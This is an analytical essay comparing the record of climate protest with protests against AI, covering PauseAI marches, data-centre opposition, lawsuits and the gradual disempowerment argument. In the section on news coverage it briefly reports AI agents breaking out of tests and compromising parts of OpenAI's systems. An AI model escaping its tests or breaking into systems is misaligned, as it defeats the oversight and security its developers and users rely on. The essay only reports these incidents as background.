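Some German cities made a similar exchange with Last Generation on an even smaller scale. Clean Energy Wire reports that the group offered to stop its roadblocks wherever the authorities would commit to faster climate action or citizens' councils, and that several cities considered or negotiated such deals. In February 2023 the mayor of Hanover wrote to the parties in the federal parliament in support of the group's demands, and the blockades there stopped. Hardly any other climate protest can be linked so clearly to an official's action, but the mayor had no power over the federal policies in question.

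### Protest and American environmental laws

Case studies can't show how often protest leads to legislation, because researchers mostly study cases where policy changed. American sociologists have tried to measure this using decades of records, but their findings on legislation conflict.

Jon Agnone (2007) reported the most favourable result. He compared federal environmental laws from 1960 to 1998 with protests reported in the *New York Times*, and found that each additional protest raised the chance of a law passing by 1.2%, according to the Climate Emergency Fund. He also found that protest made politicians more responsive to public opinion. An earlier version of his analysis, described in the University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004), covered 406 laws from 1960 to 1994 and gave a higher estimate of 2.2% per protest.

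Those 406 laws amount to about 11.6 a year. If the later estimate applies to the yearly number of laws, one more protest in the newspaper would add this much:

11.6 × 0.012 ≈ 0.14 laws

At that rate, it would take about seven protests to produce one extra law, counting minor laws. Grist's *Where does our power originate*, an essay urging environmentalists to protest more, used Agnone's figures to predict that one round of rallies with a budget of $100,000 would improve the odds of federal climate action by up to 10%, while $150 million a year of lobbying and public campaigns would achieve nothing measurable. Agnone's figures are an average over four decades of very different laws, so they can't support a forecast about one campaign.

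In *Cross-Cutting Influences of Environmental Protest and Legislation*, Olzak and Soule (2009) found no direct effect of protest on the passage of laws between 1961 and 1990. Congress held more hearings on the environment after what they call institutional activity, meaning pressure through official channels such as lobbying. The Climate Emergency Fund's main entry on the study includes the finding about hearings but omits the one about laws, although the fund mentions the weak effect on final outcomes several pages later.

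Agnone later helped to narrow the claim. In *Movement organizations, synergistic tactics and environmental public policy*, Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2010) linked every kind of movement activity to more hearings, with the strongest link for the growth of national organisations. They found evidence of a direct effect on laws only when protest and institutional activity were both high. In *Useless Protest*, Giugni studied the environmental, antinuclear and peace movements from the 1970s to 1995 and found little or no effect on policy unless protest coincided with favourable public opinion and allies in government.

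Agnone's first result is less believable than the later ones, partly because it may reflect reverse causation. Olzak and Soule found that protest rose after institutional activity. If activists protest once a bill is already making progress, protests will come before laws without causing them. Elections also make the effect of protest harder to isolate, since Congress passed the great majority of these laws in election years. And both protest and environmental legislation were unusually common around 1970, so any analysis of a few dozen years will tend to link them.

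The choice of cases can inflate the effect as well. Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters (2020) note that most studies of protest follow one movement or issue in one country. The American environmental movement is a natural choice because a series of well-known laws passed while it was active. A Belgian study by Walgrave and Vliegenthart reduces this problem by comparing many issues from 1993 to 2000. According to the Climate Emergency Fund, each additional peaceful demonstration on an issue led to 0.8% more discussion of it in ministers' meetings and 1% more laws about it. These figures are close to Agnone's. But people also demonstrate more about issues the government is already working on, so the Belgian estimate, like his, may be too high.

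### State emissions and the first Earth Day

A few researchers have compared protest directly with pollution rather than with policy. *Going Green* (2018), by Muñoz, Olzak and Soule, linked more protest in American states to lower carbon dioxide emissions. The researchers adjusted for each state's political leanings, economic output, population, petrol taxes, environmental policies and reliance on the fossil fuel industry, which makes a simple difference between industrial and non-industrial states a less likely explanation.

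Holding policy constant makes the result harder to interpret, though. If protest works mainly by changing state laws, most of its effect should disappear once researchers account for those laws. The remaining link could mean that protesters stopped individual power plants or persuaded companies and residents to change. It could also mean that states with growing protest were changing in other ways, such as by attracting young graduates and service jobs while old factories closed.

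*Every Day Is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2023) handles such differences better. It studies the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970, when 20 to 25 million Americans joined marches, teach-ins and litter clean-ups. It compares what happened over the next two decades in places where it rained that day and places where it did not.

Among people who were under 20 at the time, those from places where it rained more that day were more opposed to environmental spending 7 to 23 years later. One standard deviation more rain was associated with 0.08 standard deviations more opposition. Rain on other days that April generally had no such effect. For adults of all ages, the result was weak and disappeared when the researchers made further adjustments.

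Rainier places also had more carbon monoxide in the air, by 0.086 standard deviations, or about 0.12 parts per million compared with an average of 1.76. A slightly larger share of babies there had congenital abnormalities in the 1980s. The researchers found no effect on other pollutants such as ozone and sulphur dioxide. They had expected this, because those gases drift hundreds of miles while carbon monoxide comes mostly from local traffic.

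Albion, Michigan, shows how one day might have such a long effect. Volunteers there cleaned up a stretch of river that is now a park, the city opened a recycling centre, and the student who had led the clean-up spent his career in environmental organisations. But the researchers could barely check that rain had kept people at home, because the best survey from the period had 1,300 young adults, of whom only 48 recalled joining any protest in 1970. The data compare places with more and less rain, so Grist went beyond them in reporting that places with less protest on Earth Day had dirtier air 20 years later. Nor can anyone use the data to calculate how much each extra participant achieved.

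Comparing rainy and dry counties also misses Earth Day's effect on the policies it is best known for. Historians credit Earth Day with helping to bring about the Clean Air Act and other federal laws, which applied in both groups of counties.

### Pipelines, mines and fracking

Protesters who physically block a project don't need a new law, so their successes should be easier to see. Temper, Avila and colleagues (2020), in *Movements shaping climate futures*, mapped 649 local conflicts over energy projects around the world. Companies or governments had cancelled, suspended or delayed more than a quarter of the projects. The Climate Emergency Fund gives the results for fossil fuels by type:

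| Opposed projects | Share | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pipelines | 39% | Stopped, suspended or lost key investors |
| Coal mines and power plants | 28% | Cancelled or delayed |
| Fracking | 26% | Cancelled |
| Oil and gas extraction | 18% | Protesters' demands met |

The rows have different definitions of success, so the table doesn't show that pipelines are easier to stop than fracking. A pipeline that lost an investor and opened two years late would count towards the 39%.

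The fund's conclusion that these movements are "highly effective" needs a comparison with projects nobody opposed, because large energy projects often run into trouble over money, permits or falling fuel prices. If 25% of unopposed pipelines also stopped, stalled or lost investors (an invented figure), protest could account for about 14 of the 39 percentage points. Even that might be too much, because campaigners have good reason to pick projects that already look weak, and investors may leave because of those same weaknesses. Researchers are also likely to hear about the larger and longer conflicts, so the data may leave out cases such as a village that gave up after one meeting.

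Blocking a project doesn't always help the climate. The 649 cases include low-carbon energy projects, and Temper and colleagues found that hydropower caused more conflicts than any other low-carbon source. Resistance was also often dangerous, and activists were assassinated in 10% of all cases.

The campaign against fracking in Britain is one of the better examples of success. Oscar Berglund, in Jones and Youngs, writes that the protests of the 2010s helped end fracking there. Years of blockades delayed drilling and made it politically awkward, but earth tremors at a site in Lancashire were the immediate reason for the government's ban in November 2019. Liz Truss lifted the ban as prime minister in September 2022, and her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored it the following month. By then local opposition had turned many Conservative MPs against fracking, which is probably the protesters' most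 lasting contribution.

### Laws against protest

Governments have also responded to climate protest with laws restricting it, and these are as much a policy effect as a carbon price is. The UK Parliament passed two major laws of this kind for England and Wales.

The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 let the police restrict noisy protests and allowed courts to jail people for blocking a road. It also put public nuisance, an offence that judges had developed, into statute with a maximum sentence of ten years, where previously there had been no maximum. The government introduced the bill in March 2021, before Insulate Britain or Just Stop Oil existed, so neither group can have prompted it. Extinction Rebellion is a more likely cause, since London's police had asked for stronger powers after the April 2019 occupation. But part of the act had another origin, as the government's law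 reform advisers had recommended a statutory public nuisance offence in 2015.

By the four tests, the Public Order Act 2023 has a stronger link to disruptive climate groups than any of the climate policies above. In autumn 2021, while Insulate Britain was blocking the M25, the home secretary, Priti Patel, announced new measures against such tactics. The government added them to the earlier bill that November, the House of Lords rejected them in January 2022, and most of them returned in the 2023 act. The act made it a crime for protesters to attach themselves to objects or to each other, to dig tunnels, or to interfere with major roads and other key infrastructure. It also lets courts ban individuals from protesting. Ministers named the groups they had in mind, and the offences closely match those groups' tactics.

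Britain might have introduced new restrictions on protest even without disruptive climate groups. The 2022 bill shows that the government already wanted them, and Berglund and colleagues note that other countries have also tightened their laws. They also cite a YouGov poll from February 2022, when Just Stop Oil was only just starting. In that poll, 35% of people thought the policing of protest was not strict enough, 16% thought it was too strict, and 63% supported making tactics such as roadblocks and slow marches a crime. Disruptive groups probably determined which tactics the 2023 act targeted and gave ministers an easy argument for it. Once the laws were in force, police used them mainly against Just Stop Oil.

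Berglund and colleagues therefore call the group "possibly" or "somewhat" counterproductive in this respect, although they think it unfair to blame the people the laws punish. The American sociologist Dana Fisher, by contrast, told Grist that activists face repression when their activism is starting to work. That may sometimes be true, but governments also punish groups that are merely unpopular, so a crackdown is poor evidence of success.

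The courts also became harsher. In July 2024 a judge jailed five Just Stop Oil activists for planning the 2022 blockade of the M25. Roger Hallam, who also co-founded Extinction Rebellion, received five years and the others four each. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal cut Hallam's sentence to four years and the others' to between two and a half and three. It rejected most of the other appeals heard with theirs, including those of the two women who threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. But in May 2025 the court ruled against the government, confirming that it had acted unlawfully in 2023 when it used a regulation to let the police restrict protests that caused anything "more than minor" disruption. Parliament has since tightened the law again with rules on cumulative disruption.

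German authorities relied mostly on existing laws. Prosecutors charged people who glued themselves to roads with coercion, Bavarian police held some of them in preventive custody for up to 30 days, and in May 2023 police searched properties in seven states on suspicion that Last Generation was a criminal organisation. A spokesman for the UN secretary-general responded that climate activists needed protection. The conservative opposition wanted harsher penalties, but most experts who testified to parliament's legal affairs committee said existing law was sufficient, according to Clean Energy Wire. Germany and Britain faced similar tactics in the same years, so the tactics alone can't explain why only Britain passed major new national laws against them.

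The British public seems to favour milder penalties for disruptive protest in general than the law allows. When Berglund and colleagues asked in 2023 about the most appropriate punishment for nonviolent but disruptive protest, such as blocking a road, only 29% chose prison. Another 39% wanted a minor punishment or none, and 25% preferred alternatives such as a large fine or community service. But in a 2024 survey, a majority welcomed the sentences that Just Stop Oil activists had received. Berglund and colleagues had deliberately asked their question before mentioning the group, so dislike of Just Stop Oil may explain much of the difference.

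## What have protests against AI achieved so far?

Local opponents have helped stop or delay dozens of American data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Marches against AI development itself are newer and far smaller than climate marches. They have attracted some news coverage, but nobody has shown that they changed public opinion or the law.

### Who protests against AI, and why

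PauseAI wants an international treaty that would stop companies from training more advanced AI models until there are good enough safeguards. Stop AI, a group based around San Francisco, opposes the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

PauseAI's supporters mostly talk about catastrophe. At its November march in London, one protester warned of human extinction and another expected humanity to lose control of AI, according to Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. They fear a sudden loss of human influence, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions.

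Pull the Plug, a newer British group, is more concerned with who makes the decisions. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* objects to surveillance, misinformation, the use of copyrighted work and environmental damage, and calls for "greater democratic oversight and regulation". These demands concern human influence, but the group wants to take power back from technology companies rather than from machines.

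Other protesters worry about their work. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) describes artists organising over copyright, jobs and creative control. A student at a London march in December spoke of graduating into widespread unemployment. This worry about work is the complaint closest to gradual disempowerment, since people have influence partly because others need their work.

People who oppose a local data centre usually have more immediate reasons. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Royle, 2026), a report in the newspaper Socialist Worker, describes 35 people who came to the December march from north Devon, where they are fighting a huge data centre planned near Great Torrington. A farmer among them feared for the water supply after a severe drought, though the developer says its cooling system would not drain local water. A campaigner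 against a development of luxury housing, offices and a data centre on Brick Lane in east London said it would speed up gentrification in an area with a severe housing crisis. One of the Devon campaigners also complained that there had been no genuine consultation, but he wanted influence over a planning decision.

These groups have begun to march together. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a coalition in London asked the government for a global pause on research into the most advanced AI, and for citizens' assemblies on AI whose decisions the government would have to carry out. The call for assemblies resembles one of Extinction Rebellion's original demands. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd, "We do not agree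 on everything," but said they had all concluded that AI should slow down.

Some people who fear advanced AI do not welcome such alliances. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist now working on AI safety, who expects people with a poor understanding of the technology to overwhelm the movement. He gives arguments about data centres' water use as an example. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks such critics underestimate the public. But she also says climate groups can use very different tactics because they share one goal, limiting global heating, and she isn't sure AI groups could find an equivalent. The demand to "slow down" may be vague enough to unite them on a march, but a council that rejects a data centre over its water use barely slows AI, and a treaty on superintelligence would not help an illustrator who has lost work.

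### The marches of 2026

PauseAI held its first British protest in 2023, outside the London office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Two people came, one of whom now directs PauseAI UK, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). The table lists some of the protests in 2026.

| Date | Protest | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London, past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta | Just over 300 |
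| 17 September | San Francisco, outside a software conference | About two dozen |
| 20 October | Walkout in 50 American cities and campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI's office |
| 21 November | London, from the BBC to Downing Street | "Hundreds", or about 1,000 |
| 5 December | London, the same route | "Hundreds" |

Organisers supplied some of these figures. The February count comes from PauseAI (2026), which called the march the largest ever held specifically about AI. A volunteer's account, Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), claims that "thousands" took part. The lower figure is more believable because PauseAI had no reason to undercount its own march.

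The turnout figure for 21 November is less certain. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reports close to a thousand people, most of them young. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, also gives a figure of around 1,000, but neither cites a source for it. Anadolu and Haberler's *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026) both report hundreds.

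Mills reports that Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug organised the December march together, while Royle names only Pull the Plug. The demonstrators carried giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon. Pull the Plug had planned a public meeting afterwards to discuss the results of what it calls Britain's first major citizens' assembly on AI.

In the United States, the two San Francisco rallies were tiny. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people at the September rally. The October walkout was more ambitious. Its organiser, Irreplaceable, is a non-profit launched in August by climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and trade unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including the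 Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, and the union National Nurses United. If all 50 places in the walkout had drawn only as many people as OpenAI's office did, about 24, the national total would have been about 1,200, but rallies in New York and Los Angeles may well have been larger.

Protests against AI have been small by the standards of the climate movement. About 3,000 people joined a school strike for the climate in Hamburg alone on 13 November 2026, a week before PauseAI's largest rally and years after the school strikes had peaked.

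### News came before the crowds

PauseAI UK gained far more supporters from the news than its marches could have brought in. In September 2026, tens of thousands of people signed up in about two weeks. Foot links the surge to reports of AI agents hacking companies and to warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Most of these people had joined before the group demonstrated outside Downing Street on 15 September.

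The people who marched in November had spent months hearing about AI agents that broke out of their tests, including a July incident in which agents compromised parts of OpenAI's systems. If public concern about AI rose that autumn, this news could explain both the concern and the larger crowd, so any estimate of the later marches' effect would have to account for the news.

Signing up also takes much less commitment than marching. Even if "tens of thousands" means only 20,000 and everyone at the November rally was a new member, at most one in twenty new members attended.

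Any effect of AI protests on public opinion would be hard to detect. Even the German climate protests that made the national evening news raised concern about climate change by only about one percentage point, too small a change for an ordinary poll to detect.

The available polls show what people think about AI but not whether protest changed their views. Transformer cites a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology. In it, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. That rise came before even 300 people had marched, so the marches of 2026 can't have caused it, though it may have made them easier to organise.

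Survey experiments like those on Just Stop Oil would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could show people a report of a PauseAI march, a blocked office or neither, then ask about AI treaties and jobs. Since fewer people have firm opinions about PauseAI than about Just Stop Oil, a single report might well shift their views more, in either direction.

### Meetings, but no new law

The main AI rules of recent years came before any mass protest against AI, so protest can't be credited with them. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the EU passed its AI Act in 2024. Transformer attributes parts of both to experts who worked inside governments or lobbied them. President Trump later cancelled the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Some campaigners now want a mass movement partly because insiders could not protect these gains.

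Protesters have since gained some access to politicians. PauseAI UK's own review, *One year of PauseAI UK*, reports that people who attended one of its events later met their members of the European Parliament. PauseAI UK also hopes to work with one member, Brando Benifei, on rules for AI that companies use internally. It considers the February march a success because it brought different groups together and newspapers such as *The Independent* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered it. These are early steps that could lead to policy changes such as amendments, but the review doesn't report any.

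Britain still had no law specifically regulating AI in October 2026, according to a House of Commons Library briefing cited by CiudadCCS. Ministers have said that companies developing the most powerful models need binding controls, which is close to part of what the marchers want. But that summer's incidents gave ministers a strong reason to say this even without the marches.

### The threat against OpenAI

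In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because an activist, said to be a senior member of Stop AI, had reportedly made a threat. Transformer reports that Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned all violence.

The incident raised the same question about radical flanks as Just Stop Oil had. Anton Leicht, a researcher who opposes building a mass movement, had already argued that such a movement would expose respectable AI safety organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters".

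PauseAI's London march three months later was its largest until then, so the threat evidently didn't stop the movement from growing. But the march is weak evidence about the wider public, because the marchers were committed supporters in another country, and the people most likely to be put off would never have come. To find out whether the threat harmed PauseAI, researchers would have needed to ask ordinary Americans about the group before and after the threat.

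Other activists have tried legal, nonviolent tactics that are harder to ignore than a march. In 2025 a handful of people in the San Francisco area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against superintelligence. Michael Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London office, told Transformer that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company. He cited media attention as a sign of support, but that is a much smaller achievement than changing what DeepMind builds.

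### Data centres stopped or delayed

Opponents of data centres have achieved more, because local officials can refuse permission for a building. Two organisations track the results in the United States, and they count different things.

| Quarter of 2026 | Tracker | What it counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
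| Second | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Third | Relae | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

The third-quarter figures in *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) are the clearest evidence of an effect. Relae counted only projects that ended after community opposition and found 16, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and stopped four more with zoning bans on data centres. Residents' objections very probably contributed to the official decisions in those 11 cases. The developers of the other five withdrew, perhaps because of the opposition, but they may also have had trouble with money or electricity supply.

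The earlier figures are much broader because they count a project delayed by two months alongside one that will never open. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* called the first quarter's record "a structural shift rather than a cyclical spike". But its count fell 40% in the next quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The tracker belongs to a company, 10a Labs, and sells detailed reports on the opposition, so it has some interest in the trend looking dramatic.

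Opposition is widespread. Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, reports 833 opposition groups in 49 states, about twice as many groups as at the end of 2025. Nationally, 59% oppose a local data centre, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*, which also reports that developers are fighting back and have started to win.

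In the first six weeks of 2026, state politicians introduced more than 300 bills on data centres, and members of both parties proposed statewide bans or pauses in 14 states, according to Data Center Watch. In Maine, a ban failed by one vote in the House. South Dakota's governor signed two laws placing new requirements on large data centres, Data Center Watch reports. The timing is consistent with protests having had an effect, but politicians also had their own reasons to worry about the cost of electricity.

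Nobody has shown that these protests slowed AI development. A company refused in one county can apply in the next, just as buyers can replace oil from a cancelled well, so the $64 billion of planned investment doesn't measure how much computing power was lost. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to know how many of the projects moved elsewhere and how many unopposed projects were also cancelled.

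### Lawsuits over chatbots and books

Lawsuits are another way to put pressure on AI companies. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, following a similar suit by Florida in June. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company says it has "industry-leading" protections for young users and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

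State officials, not protesters, brought these suits, which concern injuries to individual users rather than the loss of human influence. The suits could still change how companies behave. Their core accusation is that OpenAI misled the public about its product, and climate claimants have won most of their cases about misleading claims. But a company can respond to such a ruling with warnings, age checks or more careful advertising, and keep developing more capable models.

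Writers and publishers have sued over the use of their work to train AI. These lawsuits are closer to the protesters' complaints about jobs. The largest result so far is a $1.5 billion settlement by the AI company Anthropic, which a court gave final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026). That is far more than any climate claimant has won from an oil company for global warming. However, the settlement covered pirated copies of books, not training AI on them. In June 2025, two California judges ruled in favour of AI companies on training itself, although one said that such copying would often be illegal.

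## What do the climate results suggest for resisting gradual AI disempowerment?

The climate results suggest that protest could make people notice gradual disempowerment and could stop particular uses of AI. They give much less reason to expect that protest would change the economic incentives behind disempowerment. Nobody has tested this directly for AI, so every comparison depends on how closely AI resembles climate change in the relevant respect.

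### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, companies and cultures serve people for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP.

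AI could weaken that need without anyone planning it, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Suppose a firm replaces its accountants with cheaper AI, and its rivals must do the same or lose business. As this spreads, the government collects less tax from workers and more from AI companies' profits, so it has less reason to pay for schools or listen to voters. If it also automates the police and the civil service, it employs fewer people who might refuse an unjust order. AI companies can also spend their growing wealth on lobbying to protect their position.

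A government could respond by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions. They expect these laws to be mostly temporary fixes, because companies would have strong reasons to evade them and countries without them might grow richer. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

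Kulveit and colleagues offer an argument supported by historical examples, and other writers dispute parts of it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article, expects people to keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that elections could continue while politicians leave more and more of the substance of law to AI systems. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios like theirs and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A political backlash could interrupt that progress.

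### Which climate findings carry over

In the table, "well supported" means that the climate evidence is fairly consistent and there is no strong reason to expect a different result for AI. "Plausible" findings have some support but depend on conditions that may not hold for AI. "Speculative" findings have little evidence.

| Climate finding | Transfer to AI | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Protests in the national news draw attention to their issue | Well supported | AI incidents may matter far more than marches |
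| Large protests make slightly more people worried | Plausible | Most people are worried already |
| Disruption makes a group unpopular | Well supported | Few people know any AI group yet |
| A group can become famous while its demand stays unknown | Plausible | The evidence is mostly about Just Stop Oil |
| Radical groups raise support for moderate ones | Plausible | The gains were small and perhaps brief |
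| Marches win votes for a sympathetic party | Speculative | AI has no equivalent of the Greens |
| Courts can force a government to act | Plausible for one decision, speculative for a whole economy | Nobody has a legal right to be needed |
| Opponents can stop a named project | Well supported | The company may build elsewhere |
| Protest speeds up national laws | Speculative | The climate evidence is itself thin |

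German climate protests raised concern most when fewer people were already worried, so the effect of AI protests may depend on how many people already worry about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five American surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In a June 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. In 2021, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by only about two to one. In a September 2026 poll reported in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 73% said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

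How much room this leaves depends on the question. In Germany, a protest added about 0.8 percentage points when 90% of people were already concerned, and about 1.4 points more for every ten points below that. If AI followed the same pattern, a march would add roughly this much:

73% concerned (human survival): 0.8 + 1.7 × 1.4 ≈ 3.2 points

89% concerned (52% plus the 37% in the middle): 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.4 ≈ 0.9 points

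These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. More than 80% of Germans were already concerned about climate change when that study began, so the first figure extrapolates well beyond its data. Chance may also explain part of the German pattern.

AI has more room to gain in salience. About four in ten voters in the November 2026 midterm elections called the economy the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that in the spring, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, compared with 93% for inflation. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. The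 staff may have underestimated the issue, or it may have grown over the summer. The most reliable effect of climate protest has also been on attention, though that effect was often brief.

Campaigners would also have to explain what they want. Few people could describe Just Stop Oil's demand, and "no new oil licences" is much simpler than anything a campaign against gradual disempowerment could ask for. It might help to protest somewhere that shows the problem, such as a benefits office that has replaced its staff with AI, although in one experiment people's reactions to a climate blockade didn't depend on its target.

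A radical AI group might help moderate ones a little, as some of the climate studies found. But this effect depends on people contrasting the groups, which requires having heard of both, and most people probably couldn't tell PauseAI from Stop AI.

German voters moved by the school strikes could vote Green, but Americans worried about AI have no obvious party to vote for. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% trust neither party. This could change quickly if one party took up the issue.

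Courts are a poor place to challenge gradual disempowerment as a whole. They need a claimant, a duty and a provable harm, but everybody loses a little influence at once, no law entitles people to remain economically necessary, and most of the harm lies in the future. The closest precedent is the German climate ruling of 2021, which also concerned future harm, but the judges could rely on estimates of how much carbon dioxide the country could still emit. Nobody has a comparable estimate for human influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI, and courts might one day be able to use these measures.

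Named projects are easier to fight. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, with 48% of all respondents strongly opposed. Local governments have rejected several. But people could also lose influence through software that thousands of employers and agencies buy separately, with no building site to blockade. The nearest equivalent to a pipeline is a single contract or system. Redden and colleagues found 61 automated systems that Western governments had cancelled by 2020, including some for detecting benefit fraud. Protest contributed in some cases, but many of the systems also worked badly, and a system that works well would be harder to stop.

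### Does protest lose its force?

Kulveit and colleagues expect protest to become less effective as states rely less on people. A government with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down early, and it would lose less by ignoring protesters.

Gradual disempowerment would weaken some kinds of protest sooner than others. A strike loses its force once the employer can replace the strikers. A blockade works as long as the delay costs somebody money and the police hold back. A march works mostly through news coverage and votes, so it could keep its force as long as elections can remove a government. Most of the measured effects of climate protest came through attention and votes, so they are less vulnerable to automation than a trade union's power.

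Elections are not fully protected, though. Transformer reports that a network of political funds called Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and oppose those who don't. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Governments can also weaken protest without new technology, as Britain did with its laws of 2022 and 2023.

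For now, governments still need the tax they collect from workers. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the budgets of EU countries. Automating public services saves money but shifts income from wages to capital, which these countries tax less. In the main scenario, if spending on services keeps up with demand, the lost tax revenue exceeds the savings in all but two member states. The model assumes full employment, so the real loss could be larger. Finance ministries therefore have their own reason to be wary of automation until they find a way to tax AI instead.

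*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, argues that governments must pass it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. It compares the danger to states that live on oil money and says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil pays for public jobs and services. The more relevant similarity is that citizens there can't vote their rulers out. Norway also has a lot of oil but remains a democracy, probably because it was one long before it found any. This supports acting early but not the tax in particular, because a state that lived on AI revenue would depend less on its citizens, however early it passed the law.

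If the argument is right, campaigners should prefer rules that keep people necessary to rules that compensate them for no longer being needed. They should seek those rules while workers and voters still have leverage, although the harm is hardest to see at that stage. An early win may also not last, as Germany's climate law showed. If campaigners had to defend an AI law after automation had spread, they might have much less power than when they won it.

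Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the campaign against the British slave trade, which quickly turned public opinion against a business deeply embedded in the economy. But Parliament didn't ban the trade until 1807, twenty years after campaigners formed their main committee, and full abolition of slavery took about three more decades. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that leading AI developers and researchers tend to expect artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work, within about five years. The advice to act early is still speculative, since no democracy has gone through such a transition.

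### The dispute over mass protest

People who want to make AI safer disagree about whether to build a mass movement. Until recently, most of them worked inside AI companies, governments and think tanks. Social Change Lab argued in 2025 that movements suit the problem because AI develops quickly and unpredictably, and that movements could press companies to be as cautious as the public wants. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work in environmental policy, told Transformer that climate campaigners had learned not to let industry "set the narrative". Some advocates of protest also worry that AI companies use their safety researchers to look responsible while building ever more powerful models.

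In a related argument from 2023, the writer Erik Hoel wrote that activism was the right response to climate change in 1970, even though nobody had a foolproof plan. This would apply well to gradual disempowerment, since nobody has a plan for resisting that either. But the precedent is discouraging, because global carbon dioxide emissions have more than doubled since 1970.

The researcher Anton Leicht fears that a mass movement would tie serious organisations to unpopular protesters. He also expects the movement's slogans to crowd out workable policy. The climate evidence has different implications for each objection.

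The climate results give limited support to the fear that disruptive protest discredits a cause. People who disliked disruptive protesters rarely became less worried about the climate, and moderate groups usually lost no support. But British ministers did use Just Stop Oil's unpopularity against Labour, and AI companies could use unpopular protesters against their critics in the same way. Leicht is also concerned about how policymakers see AI safety organisations, but nearly all the climate studies surveyed the public. The Belgian experiment on politicians suggests that large, united crowds persuade them most, but AI marches so far have been small and their supporters want different things.

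The fear that protest leads to bad policy looks weaker. When Britain set its net-zero target, Parliament adopted the date its expert advisers recommended, not Extinction Rebellion's. Leaving the policy to experts worked because they had a detailed plan ready. If a large movement demanded action on gradual disempowerment tomorrow, ministers would have no such plan and might well adopt a slogan instead.

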